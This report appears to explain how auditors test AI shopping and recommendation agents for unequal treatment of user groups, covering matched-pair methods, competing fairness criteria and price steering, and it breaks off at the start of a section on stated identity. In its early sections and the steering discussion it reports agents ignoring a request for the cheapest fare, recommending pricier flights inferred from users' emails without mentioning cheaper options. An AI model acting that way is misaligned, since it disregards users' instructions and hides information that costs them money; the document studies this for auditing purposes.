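# Auditing AI recommendation and shopping agents for unequal outcomes between groups of users

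## What does an audit of a recommendation agent test?

A recommendation agent is a computer system that finds, ranks or buys things for a person. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. People ask these agents for flights, health insurance, televisions and presents. Many agents can also open the user's email, calendar or purchase history, so two people who type the same words may see different suggestions.

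An audit is a planned test of a system's behaviour against a stated expectation. Audits of recommendation agents test whether the suggestions, prices or quality of help differ between groups of users, such as rich and poor, women and men, or speakers of different dialects. The expectation might be that the agent recommends the same flights when only the user's name changes. The auditor sends the agent many requests, changes the details that signal the user's group, and compares the answers. Auditors often work outside the company that runs the agent and cannot see its code or records.

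### How many people shop with AI

Most US adults have now used AI to research products. In a February 2026 survey of 1,035 US adults by the firm Envision Horizons, 63.1% had done so, up from 49% a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see*. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives a lower figure of 54% of adults for any shopping task. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites the National Retail Federation, a trade body, which reported that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend.

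Only 23% of adults trust AI to handle a transaction for them, according to Wahba. In *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, Manic (2026) puts the agents' share of Black Friday orders at about one in 6,150.

Web traffic falls somewhere in between, and it is hard to measure. The consultancy Bain found that AI assistants supply less than 1% of retailers' visits. But Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits from AI sources to US retail sites rose 91% in a year and ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. Adobe counts only shoppers who click a link, and many never do. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among people who hadn't visited the shop in the preceding seven days, an assistant's mention of a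 product raised next-day visits to it from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. Yet 89% of visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant, and 54% followed an ordinary web search. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the result, but their finding fits the survey numbers, since the assistant can shape a choice even when the shop records the visit as coming from a search. For now, an assistant's suggestions therefore matter more to an auditor than the checkout does.

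Several agents can already make purchases. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a digital wallet that lets its personal agents, called dots, pay by card. The wallet is available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Meta's agent, Muse, reached the top of the App Store in September (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*). Amazon's Buy For Me feature lets users buy from other retailers' sites inside Amazon's own app (Soper and Day, *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, 2025). Amazon blocked Muse from its own site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026), but other retailers accept such agents (Marketplace, *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping*, 2026). Two shoppers with different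 agents may therefore be choosing from different sets of shops before either agent has ranked anything.

### From request to purchase

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested agents with requests as simple as "I have a meeting in Chicago". Tracing how an agent handles that request shows where different users can start to get different results.

The request contains no information about money. In the experiment, every persona (an invented user with fixed attributes) is named Alex and makes the same request, so the request cannot cause a difference in results. Real users' requests differ in spelling, dialect and language, and the agent often receives their location too.

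Priyanshu and colleagues describe three ways an agent can get personal data about its user. It can look up a database field, such as income or employer, or call a profile tool that returns the user's attributes. Or it can read the user's inbox and draw inferences. For example, a quarterly letter about an investment portfolio implies wealth, even if the user didn't mean to disclose it. The agent also chooses which emails to open. When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash open only two emails, it chose the two about finance in 97% of trials.

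In the experiment, every user's agent chooses from the same options, a catalogue of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago priced from $91 to $883. An agent on the open web writes its own searches, and it could add "business class" for one user and "cheap" for another. The first user's results would then leave out the cheaper flight, and a test of the ranking alone would miss the cause. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) argues for this reason that tests of agents should cover retrieval, tool use and the whole sequence of steps.

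An audit can test how an agent ranks the options it returns, such as five flights. In one example from the study, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. Without personal data, the agent returned a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's data, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 seat was still on sale. This example was picked to illustrate the study's argument, so it shows that such a switch can happen but not how often.

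An audit also tests the **explanation** the agent gives for each of the five flights. Explanations can differ between users as much as the flights do, and they can omit information. When wealthy personas asked for the cheapest option and got a more expensive one, the models rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight existed. Each user sees only one list, so it takes an audit to find a pattern.

**The purchase.** *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that users of OpenAI's wallet review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A user who delegates this way may never look at the options, so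 any difference in how the agent ranks them changes what people pay.

### Products, prices and quality

An agent's users can end up with unequal results in three ways, and each calls for its own measurement.

*Steering* means moving a user towards some options by selection or ranking while the price of each option stays fixed. The $601 ticket is a case of it. Auditors usually measure steering by the price gap:

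price gap = average price recommended to group A − average price recommended to group B

If an agent's suggestions average $300 for wealthy users and $200 for poor users who make the same request, the gap is $100. Priyanshu and colleagues further divide steering into moving a user to a better cabin, which at least gives the user something for the extra money, and moving them to a more expensive seat in the same cabin.

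*Personalised pricing* means charging people different prices for the same item based on data about them. The seller sets these prices, and an honest agent may simply pass them on. In a fixed catalogue nobody can change a price, so any gap must come from the agent's choices. On a live site, a $100 gap could come from a better seat, a marked-up seat or both. To tell which, an auditor has to record the item as well as the price.

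*Differences in quality* may not show up in the price. An answer can be wrong, lack detail or be unsuited to the person who asked. Visa, the card network, told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and Wahba reports that only 57% of their shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some agents failed because they didn't ask the right questions, such as whether the television had to work with games. Visa's figure is an average over shoppers, so an audit would test whether the rate is the same for people who write in a regional dialect as for people who write in standard English.

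All three concern the people who receive recommendations. A separate literature studies fairness to the people a system recommends, such as sellers, authors and doctors. An agent could be fair to all of them and still serve its users unequally, or the reverse. For example, in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three language models pick ten posts at a time from pools of 100 and examined whose posts the models chose.

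### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two terms for ways a group can end up worse off. *Disparate treatment* is treating someone differently because of their group. An example would be an agent that suggested cheaper hotels whenever the user's name was common among Black Americans, with everything else equal. *Disparate impact* is the effect of a rule that applies equally to everyone but leaves one group worse off. For example, if an agent gives fuller answers to longer questions, people who keep their questions short because they are writing in a second language would get less help.

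Pagan and colleagues measured a case of the second mechanism in their study of post authors. The models favoured posts about news and social concerns, which made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over. Although the models saw only the text, the oldest authors were over-represented among the chosen posts by 3.5 percentage points. The choices changed little when the researchers also disclosed the authors' age, race and gender.

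The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact is less clear for agents that read personal data. An email about a pension fund is a proxy for wealth, meaning data from which someone can infer an attribute the user has withheld. If an agent infers from the email that the user is rich and picks a flight accordingly, this comes close to disparate treatment. If it only ranks flights by their similarity to past purchases, and rich people have bought more expensive things, this looks more like disparate impact. Both processes can produce the same list of flights, so an auditor who sees only the list may not be able to tell which one occurred.

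### The matched pair

The basic tool of these audits is the matched pair, two requests that are identical except for a signal of the user's group. Economists developed it to solve a problem with ordinary statistics. If Black and White workers with similar schooling earn different wages, the gap might reflect one of the many things that employers see but surveys don't record.

One early remedy was to train pairs of actors and send them to job interviews. But the actors in a pair are never exactly alike, and they know what the researchers hope to find. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used fictitious résumés instead. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. At each quality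 level, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a name such as Lakisha Washington and the other a name such as Emily Walsh. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked with people in Chicago that each one suggested the intended race.

Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, which makes the callback rate about 50% higher for White-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate by as much as eight more years of experience did. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés can explain the gap.

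The result can't be seen from a single employer's decisions. Employers treated the two groups equally for 88% of the advertisements, mostly because they called nobody. They favoured the White-sounding names for about 8.4% and the African-American-sounding names for 3.5%. Any one of these employers could have had an innocent reason. There could also be an innocent reason when an agent shows one user a more expensive flight than another.

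A stronger résumé also raised callback rates more for White-sounding names (from 8.50% to 10.79%) than for African-American-sounding ones (from 6.19% to 6.70%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance). A group signal such as a name can change how much other attributes count, which is a reason to vary several attributes at once. Priyanshu and colleagues vary five two-valued attributes (finances, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood), which combine into 32 personas.

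Much of this design also works for software. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) introduces *FairGap*, a benchmark that turns fixed user profiles into pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute such as gender, and compares the ten items that a model recommends for each prompt. Repeated testing is easier than with employers, because an auditor can send an agent the same request hundreds of times. The design's limits also apply to software. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks rather than jobs or wages, and an audit of an agent's list similarly measures only what the agent suggests, which may differ from what users buy. Their names hinted at race without stating it, so some employers may not have noticed, and an agent may also miss an indirect cue. A matched pair is much better at catching disparate treatment than disparate impact, because it holds equal the characteristics,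 from vocabulary to purchase history, through which a neutral rule might hurt one group.

The larger difference is in what counts as the right answer. An employer should treat two equal résumés equally, because a name has no bearing on the work. The same is true of an agent that screens résumés for the employer. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had agents screen job applicants, recommend credit and prioritise patients, using matched files that differed only in a name signalling race and gender. In all three tasks, equal files should get equal decisions.

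A shopping agent works for the shopper, who may have given it access to their inbox so that its suggestions would suit them. Tastes sometimes differ with income. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap alone does not show harm, since wealthier travellers may prefer the better cabin and poorer ones may want to see what they can afford. An audit can test against a right answer, as it can with an employer, only when the user supplies one. If the user asks for the cheapest flight to Chicago, the right answer is the $91 ticket, whatever the inbox contains.

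## When is a different recommendation an unfair one?

When two users ask only for "a flight to Chicago" and get different flights, each may have got the one they wanted, or one user may have got a worse deal because of who they are. Researchers have proposed several conflicting criteria for telling these cases apart, so whether an agent passes an audit can depend on which one the auditor uses.

### The same list for everyone

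Under the simplest criterion, recommendations should stay the same when only the user's group changes. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a benchmark called FaiRLLM. A neutral request told ChatGPT that the user was a fan of a certain singer or film director and asked for 20 songs or films. Other versions added a word about the user, such as "female" or "African". The benchmark covers 500 singers, 500 directors and eight user attributes: age, country, gender, continent, occupation, race, religion and body type.

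They then compared each group's list with the neutral list using three similarity scores that run from 0 to 1. K is the length of the list.

- **Jaccard** = items on both lists ÷ items on at least one list. It ignores order.
- **SERP\*** gives each shared item K − rank + 1 points, where the rank is its place on the group's list. It then divides the total by the maximum, K(K + 1)/2, so shared items near the top count for more.
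- **PRAG\*** = pairs of items on the group's list that stand in the same order on the neutral list ÷ all pairs, K(K − 1)/2. An item missing from the neutral list counts as ranked below everything on it.

Suppose the neutral list is films A, B and C, and the list for women is C, A and D. Two of the four films appear on both lists, so Jaccard is 2/4 = 0.5. The shared films hold the top two places on the women's list, so SERP\* is (3 + 2)/6, or about 0.83. Of the three pairs on the women's list, only C and A have swapped order, so PRAG\* is 2/3, or about 0.67.

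Zhang and colleagues averaged each group's similarity over all requests and measured how far the groups' averages spread:

SNSR = highest group average − lowest group average

SNSV = √( Σ (group average − mean of the group averages)² ÷ number of groups )

SNSR (sensitive-to-neutral similarity range) is the difference between the highest and lowest average similarity among the groups. SNSV is the standard deviation of those averages, despite having "variance" in its name. If women's lists had an average similarity of 0.5 and men's 0.8, SNSR would be 0.3 and SNSV 0.15. Higher values count as less fair.

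The gaps between groups were larger for films than for music. For films, Jaccard similarity to the neutral list ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 across racial groups, an SNSR of 0.17. The SNSR for country was 0.19. For music, the largest SNSR was 0.06, for religion, and the smallest was 0.003, for body type. Among continents, the "African" lists were furthest from the neutral list, and they stayed relatively far from it when the researchers misspelled the word or wrote the request in Chinese. The published SERP\* scores for music, around 0.25, are too low to fit the formula when the lists overlap this much, so the other two scores are safer to rely on. These results describe the ChatGPT of 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

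In *FairEval*, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2025) applied the test to ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and found SNSR values of up to 34.79%. They also added personality traits to the requests and scored each model as 1 minus the average deviation of each personality's similarity from the mean. Both models' best scores were above 0.99. But the scale is lenient, since even race, one of the least equal attributes in the 2023 film test, would score above 0.9 on it.

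The same-list criterion is appealing because it is easy to test and doesn't require knowing what anyone likes. But SNSR doesn't quite measure it. Suppose the women's list shares ten films with the neutral list and the men's list shares the other ten. Both lists are then equally similar to the neutral list, so SNSR is zero, even if the women's and men's lists have no film in common.

The neutral list, which the model gives when users reveal nothing about their group, is also a doubtful baseline. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that when users gave no sign of their race, chatbots' suggestions were closest to those they gave White users. A group may therefore look advantaged when its list is compared with the neutral one because the model treats its members as the default.

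The main objection to a same-list test is that a changed list may be a better one. A user who tells the agent they are African may want it to use that fact. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) therefore treats sensitivity to a user's demographic group as a signal related to fairness, not as direct evidence of discrimination. On that reading, auditors can use a same-list test to decide where to investigate further.

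### Recommendations that suit each group equally well

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, made this objection to FaiRLLM and proposed comparing how well the recommendations match users' tastes. In one of their examples, a user has enjoyed comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the request mentions that the user is female, the list changes to *The Matrix*, *The Truman Show*, *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Blade Runner* and *Jurassic Park*. FaiRLLM would count most of that change as unfair. Deldjoo and Di Noia consider the change fair because the user likes two of these films, the same number as on the list generated without mentioning gender.

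Adding "teen" to a request that already includes "female" reverses the verdicts. The new list would pass a same-list test because it looks much like the neutral one, with *Ghostbusters* and *Die Hard*, but it contains nothing the user likes.

A simple formula for this criterion compares the benefit that each group receives:

benefit gap = average share of suitable recommendations in group A − the same share in group B

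For their own measure, Deldjoo and Di Noia sampled 150 users from each of two public datasets, one of film ratings and one of music listening. They put ten items from each user's earlier history in the request and used the user's later choices as the record of what they liked. They then removed any item the user hadn't later chosen from both the neutral list and the group's list, and applied the FaiRLLM scores to what was left. This tests whether both requests produce the *same* good recommendations. If the neutral list had two films the user liked and the group's list had two other films they liked just as much, the user would lose nothing, but the similarity would be zero.

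The reported disparities generally shrink when only the preferred items are counted. With users' top-rated items in the request, SNSV fell from 0.032 to 0.008 for sex, and from 0.050 to 0.031 for sex and age combined. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because few recommended items survive the filter, so every similarity score is close to zero and the scores can't spread far. Not every disparity fell, either. When the request contained a random sample of the user's history, SNSR for sex rose from 0.001 to 0.021. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models treated groups fairly, though the argument against comparing whole lists doesn't depend on them.

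This criterion comes closer to what users care about, but an auditor has to know their tastes to apply it. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* identifies this requirement as the criterion's weak point. A record of past choices omits items the user would have liked but never came across, so recommending one counts as a miss.

### The same average price

Auditors of shopping agents most often measure the price gap between groups and count any gap as unfair. The result is in dollars, and they don't need data on users' tastes.

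But a gap alone doesn't show harm, as Priyanshu and colleagues accept, because wealthier travellers may prefer better seats. An average can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose an agent shows $300 flights to half its wealthy users, $100 flights to the other half, and $200 flights to every poor user. Both groups see an average price of $200, so the gap is zero, even though no wealthy user sees the same price as any poor one.

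### The same list had the user belonged to another group

The criteria so far compare outputs. Counterfactual fairness concerns causes: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined it for predictions, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, adapted it to recommendation lists:

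P(L(z) | X = x, Z = z) = P(L(z′) | X = x, Z = z)

Recommendations are fair to a user if the chance of getting each possible list would be the same had the user belonged to a different group, such as another race. The comparison holds fixed the user's features that don't depend on that group. Li and colleagues add that users should choose which attributes count, since one person may object to recommendations based on gender and another to those based on age.

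Working out L(z′) requires a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on the others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the person's actual data to estimate background factors that their group did not cause.
2. Change the group in the equations.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group, and then the recommendation.

Kusner and colleagues use an invented car insurer to show that ignoring a person's group isn't enough to make a decision fair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge people of that race without using race. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the calculation makes the prices fair, because the insurer can separate the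 two reasons for owning a red car. An agent that never sees a user's race could make the same mistake by relying on a shopping habit that is linked to race.

Auditors rarely have a causal model, so they swap a name or a word. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, formalised this as counterfactual token fairness:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

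Here x is a text, x′ is the same text with one identity word replaced by another, f is the model's score, and ε is a small tolerance. One toxicity filter failed badly, rating "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

Garg and colleagues call their word-swap test more limited than general counterfactual fairness. In the general, causal version, a user born into another group might have had a different income, lived elsewhere and bought other things, and the agent would see those differences. A word swap, like any matched pair, holds them fixed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely indicates only one attribute, so a swap meant to change race may also change apparent class or age. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that, on medical questions, even a harmless rewording can change a model's answer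 as much as a change of gender does.

The causal version requires someone to decide what would have been different about the person, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that the definition has no clear meaning until they do. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) rejects the idea that sex is a separate cause that a model can change while leaving the rest of a person's social position intact. On this view, being a woman in a given society partly consists of the facts that the model treats as effects of her sex.

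Counterfactual fairness is also hard to apply to shopping in practice. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on facts that the user's group doesn't influence, but gender and wealth influence most of what people buy. Applied strictly, the criterion would stop an agent from using much of a purchase history, including the parts that record what the user likes. Some variants permit certain causal routes and forbid others, but then someone has to justify each permitted route.

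### Nobody would prefer another user's recommendations

Economists call a division of goods envy-free if nobody would swap their share for someone else's. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, apply this to recommendations. Every user should like their own at least as much as they would like any other user's:

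u_m(π_n) ≤ u_m(π_m) + ε, for every pair of users m and n

π_n is the system's way of choosing recommendations for user n, u_m is the average benefit user m gets, and ε is a small tolerance. Lists can differ as much as tastes do. The system fails if it gives user n something that user m would have preferred.

Each comparison uses only one person's tastes, so an auditor doesn't have to decide whether Ana's 7 out of 10 means the same as Ben's. This approach also avoids a flaw in demanding equal benefit for all. Some people are easier to please than others, so when everyone already gets the best available list, the only way to equalise benefit is to serve some people worse. In a simulation by Do and colleagues using data from the music service Last.fm, pushing towards equal benefit cut users' total benefit from 1,726 to 1,552 and left 61% of them noticeably envious, compared with none under the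 best recommendations.

To find envy, an auditor has to learn how users would respond to recommendations they never normally see. The algorithm of Do and colleagues does this by experiment:

1. Draw a random sample of users and, for each, a random set of other users for comparison.
2. At each step, show the user either their normal recommendation or the one the system would have made to a comparison user in the same situation. Record the response, such as a click.
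3. Keep a running range of plausible values for the user's average benefit from each source.
4. Drop a comparison user once the top of their range is no higher than the bottom of the range for the user's own recommendations, plus ε.
5. Report envy if the bottom of a comparison user's range rises above the top of the user's own. Report no envy if every comparison user has been dropped.
6. Throughout, return to the normal recommendations whenever further experiments might push the user's average benefit below a set fraction of its usual level.

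Checking every user against every other would take too long on a large service, so the researchers relax the goal. In their experiments, a system passes if at least 90% of users would envy no more than 10% of the others. Testing this with 95% confidence takes 41 users with 75 comparisons each, however many users the service has. When some users did envy others, the audit showed them recommendations that, on average, they liked more than their usual ones while it ran.

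These experiments were simulations that used preferences estimated from real ratings and listening records. A real audit would need the company's cooperation, because it changes what people see, and it would have to avoid revealing one user's private tastes to another. The method assumes that users' tastes and the system stay stable during the test. Do and colleagues leave a general version for groups to future work. An outside auditor could approximate the method by scoring how well the list an agent wrote for one persona fits another persona's stated tastes.

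Envy-freeness is also easy to satisfy badly. In one simulation a crude recommender gave everyone the same popular items, and nobody envied anybody.

### Doing what the user asked

If the user asks for the cheapest flight, an auditor can calculate

excess = price of the recommended flight − price of the cheapest flight that meets the user's conditions

The excess should be zero for every user. Priyanshu and colleagues found that some agents produce an excess, and that it is larger for wealthy users.

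Their figures measure the difference between groups, not how far each group's average exceeds the cheapest fare. Suppose users ask for the cheapest flight, which costs $90, and the agent's recommendations average $300 for wealthy users and $130 for poor ones. The gap between the groups is $170, but the excesses are $210 and $40, so both groups have a complaint. An agent that overshot by $100 for everyone would have no gap but would still be disobeying the request. When the agent returns several flights, the auditor should check the top one, since even a list of the five cheapest flights will average more than the cheapest.

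But people often don't give such a clear instruction, and when they do, they don't always mean it literally. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may not want to leave at 4 a.m. and change planes twice. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that models may interpret "cheapest" relative to their estimate of what the user can comfortably afford. A helpful assistant could mention a better flight for $15 more, as long as it also shows the cheapest one and labels it as the cheapest.

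### Using data only where it belongs

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which information should flow in ways that fit the setting where the person gave it. A doctor who tells a patient's employer about an illness, for example, violates this principle. Priyanshu and colleagues apply the theory to agents that read email. They count it as a breach if a message about a retirement account influences the agent's choice of flight, even when the user prefers that flight.

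An auditor can test this criterion by adding or removing data. The agent should recommend the same flights whether or not the inbox contains the message about the retirement account. Unlike the other criteria, this one doesn't require a second group of users or a view about which flight is best.

Whether an agent used data unfairly depends partly on which data belongs to which task, and that is often unclear. A calendar entry about knee surgery comes from a medical context, but many people would be glad if it led the agent to book an aisle seat. People connect their inboxes so that the agent will notice such things. One could argue that connecting an inbox gives the agent permission to use all of it, or that few people who connect one for help with travel expect the agent to estimate their wealth. Both arguments depend on what users expect, which a survey could help to settle.

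### One example, opposite verdicts

Consider a route with only two tickets, a basic seat for $100 and a comfortable one for $300. Ten wealthy users and ten poor users ask for a flight without saying more. Taking the price into account, eight of the wealthy users would prefer the comfortable seat and two the basic one. Among the poor users it is the other way round. Three agents handle the requests:

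- The **uniform agent** recommends the basic seat to everyone.
- The **stereotyping agent** estimates wealth from emails about banking, then recommends the comfortable seat to all wealthy users and the basic seat to all poor ones.
- The **history agent** looks at the seats each user has booked before and, in this example, gets everyone's preference right.

| | Uniform | Stereotyping | History |
|---|---|---|---|
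| Average price, wealthy / poor | $100 / $100 | $300 / $100 | $260 / $140 |
| Users who get the seat they prefer, wealthy / poor | 2 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| Same list when only the group signal changes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Equal preference alignment | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Equal average price | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Counterfactual fairness | Pass | Fail | Fail, if wealth shaped past bookings |
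| Envy-freeness | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Contextual integrity | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The uniform agent passes every test but one, yet it serves half the users badly. The stereotyping agent passes only the test that the uniform agent fails. It satisfies 16 of the 20 users, but the two wealthy users who wanted a basic seat would have preferred the recommendation given to poor users, and the two poor users who wanted comfort would have preferred the one given to wealthy users. The history agent satisfies all 20 users but still has a price gap of $120.

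If all 20 users also asked for the cheapest seat, the uniform agent would be right every time. Either of the other agents would be wrong for any user it still gave the $300 seat.

An auditor who reported only the price gap would rank the uniform agent first, even though it satisfies the fewest users when nobody has asked for the cheapest seat. To judge a price gap on open-ended requests, an auditor therefore needs at least some evidence of what users wanted.

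### Stereotypes that are right on average

Some people would defend the stereotyping agent's rule because it is accurate for 80% of users. If an agent knows nothing else about someone, the tastes of similar people are useful evidence.

Kantharuban and colleagues studied how far chatbots reason this way about race. They sent about 120,000 invented requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations to seven chatbots of the time. Some users stated their race, some hinted at it by using a dialect or mentioning an organisation or activity, and some gave no sign. For each list of recommendations, they calculated the average share of people of the user's race at the recommended places. The share rose most when users stated their race, and less when they only mentioned an associated organisation or activity. Dialect had a small effect that was only sometimes distinguishable from chance.

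The researchers argue that a user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" has asked the chatbot to take race into account, while someone who mentions volunteering for a particular charity has not, and may not be Black. They also argue that a chatbot should disclose when race influenced its suggestions, and found that the models failed to do this when asked.

Personalisation can be poor even when users permit it, for example if it matches a large and varied group to only a few places. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the cities in question, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained over half.

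But ignoring race can also disadvantage some users. The chatbots' default answers were closest to those for White users, so everyone else had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that fitted as well. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against treating every difference between groups as unfair. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models it reviews, 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. More than half also leave it unclear whether the right answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. FaiRLLM's requests have the same ambiguity.

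Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require treating groups differently and half of which require treating them the same. In one, a shop bans anything worn on the head, and the model must say which headpiece it could refuse to let a job applicant wear. A baseball cap is the right answer, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious dress such as a hijab. Their main score is

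DiffAware = questions where the model picks the correct group ÷ all questions where groups should be treated differently

A companion score, CtxtAware, falls when the model makes distinctions where it shouldn't. A model has to do well on both scores. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models do poorly on such tests because they default to treating everyone equally when a judgement is hard. Ten models improved when the researchers had them identify the relevant differences before deciding.

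An audit of a shopping agent could copy this two-sided design. Travellers with different passports may need different connections, because some countries require transit visas from some of them, so showing them all the same list would be a mistake. Two travellers who differ only in their names should get the same flights.

Stereotyping is easiest to justify when an agent has no other information about the user, but an agent that can hold a conversation can usually ask. A question like "Do you care more about price or comfort?" takes the user a few seconds to answer. If the agent relies on the stereotype instead, people who don't fit it get the wrong recommendation, like the two wealthy users who wanted the cheap seat.

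### Tastes shaped by past inequality

The history agent looks best of the three, but its record of past bookings may not show what people want. Someone who has always bought basic seats may like them, or may never have been able to afford anything else. An agent that relies on the record will keep recommending basic seats even if their income rises.

Kusner and colleagues describe the same problem in policing. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they make more arrests there, and a system trained on arrest records will send police back to those neighbourhoods. Those records reflect how people were treated as well as what they did. The main reason to accept counterfactual fairness despite its drawbacks is that it stops a system from relying on facts that past unfairness produced. Preference alignment and envy-freeness don't prevent this, because both take users' present tastes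 as given.

However, overriding people's tastes can be condescending and can cost them money. If an agent recommended $300 seats to poor users to make up for past inequality, the users who followed the recommendation would be paying for that correction themselves.

How much harm an agent does by recommending only familiar options depends on the product. A user who keeps seeing familiar kinds of film loses little. But if a student's relatives attended less selective universities and the agent suggests only similar ones, it could affect the rest of the student's life. In such cases, the agent can add other options, such as a selective university that offers full funding, and still leave the choice to the student. An auditor could check whether such options appear at all for each group.

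### Steering the rich up or the poor down

A $136 price gap between wealthy and poor users can arise because an agent shows wealthy users more expensive flights, shows poor users cheaper ones, or does both. To tell these apart, an auditor needs a baseline, usually the agent's recommendations when it has no personal data. Priyanshu and colleagues found that personal data raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users.

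Steering wealthy users toward expensive flights looks worse than steering poor users toward cheap ones if the agent's main duty is loyalty. The wealthy user shared private information to get help, and the agent used it to work out how much they could spend. Poor users who see cheaper flights at least keep their money. But a wealthy person can more easily afford an unnecessary $85, and may have enjoyed the better seat.

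In health insurance, steering poor users towards cheaper plans may do more harm than steering them towards expensive ones. Cheaper plans often have a higher deductible, the amount patients must pay before the insurer contributes. A poor user steered towards such a plan saves money every month but faces a larger bill if they fall ill, and has less in the bank to pay it. An audit that measured only the price gap would count this as a saving. The harm is also harder for users to notice than overpaying, because they can see a high price and may shop around, but don't know what they have missed if they never see the fuller plan.

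Whether it is worse to steer a group toward expensive options or cheap ones therefore depends on the product. Upward steering is the greater concern when the cheap option does the same job, as with two seats on the same plane, while downward steering is the greater concern when the cheap option carries more risk or closes off opportunities. An auditor should therefore report each group's shift from the baseline as well as the gap between groups, and record both the price and what users gained or lost.

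## How does an auditor signal which group a user belongs to?

An audit can compare groups only if the agent has some information about who the user is. Auditors supply it through a group signal, which can be a statement, a name, a dialect, a profile field, or a trace in old emails and chats. An ideal signal would be strong enough for the agent to detect and would change only the user's apparent group. In practice, models detect explicit signals most reliably, but real users rarely send them. More natural signals are harder to detect and also change things other than the user's apparent group.

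In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of signal. They added the signals to questions about health, salaries and legal rights whose right answers don't depend on race or gender, then ran the resulting 14.8 million prompts on three language models. They also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often it guessed "Black" when the signal pointed to a Black user.

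| Signal | LLaMA 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note saying that the user is Black | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Name (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Almost never |
| Request in African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% | Never |
| Earlier chat by a Black user | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The models' guesses about a user's group predicted their answers better than the group the auditors meant to signal. GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was White, but the race the auditors meant to signal made no clear difference.

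### A stated identity

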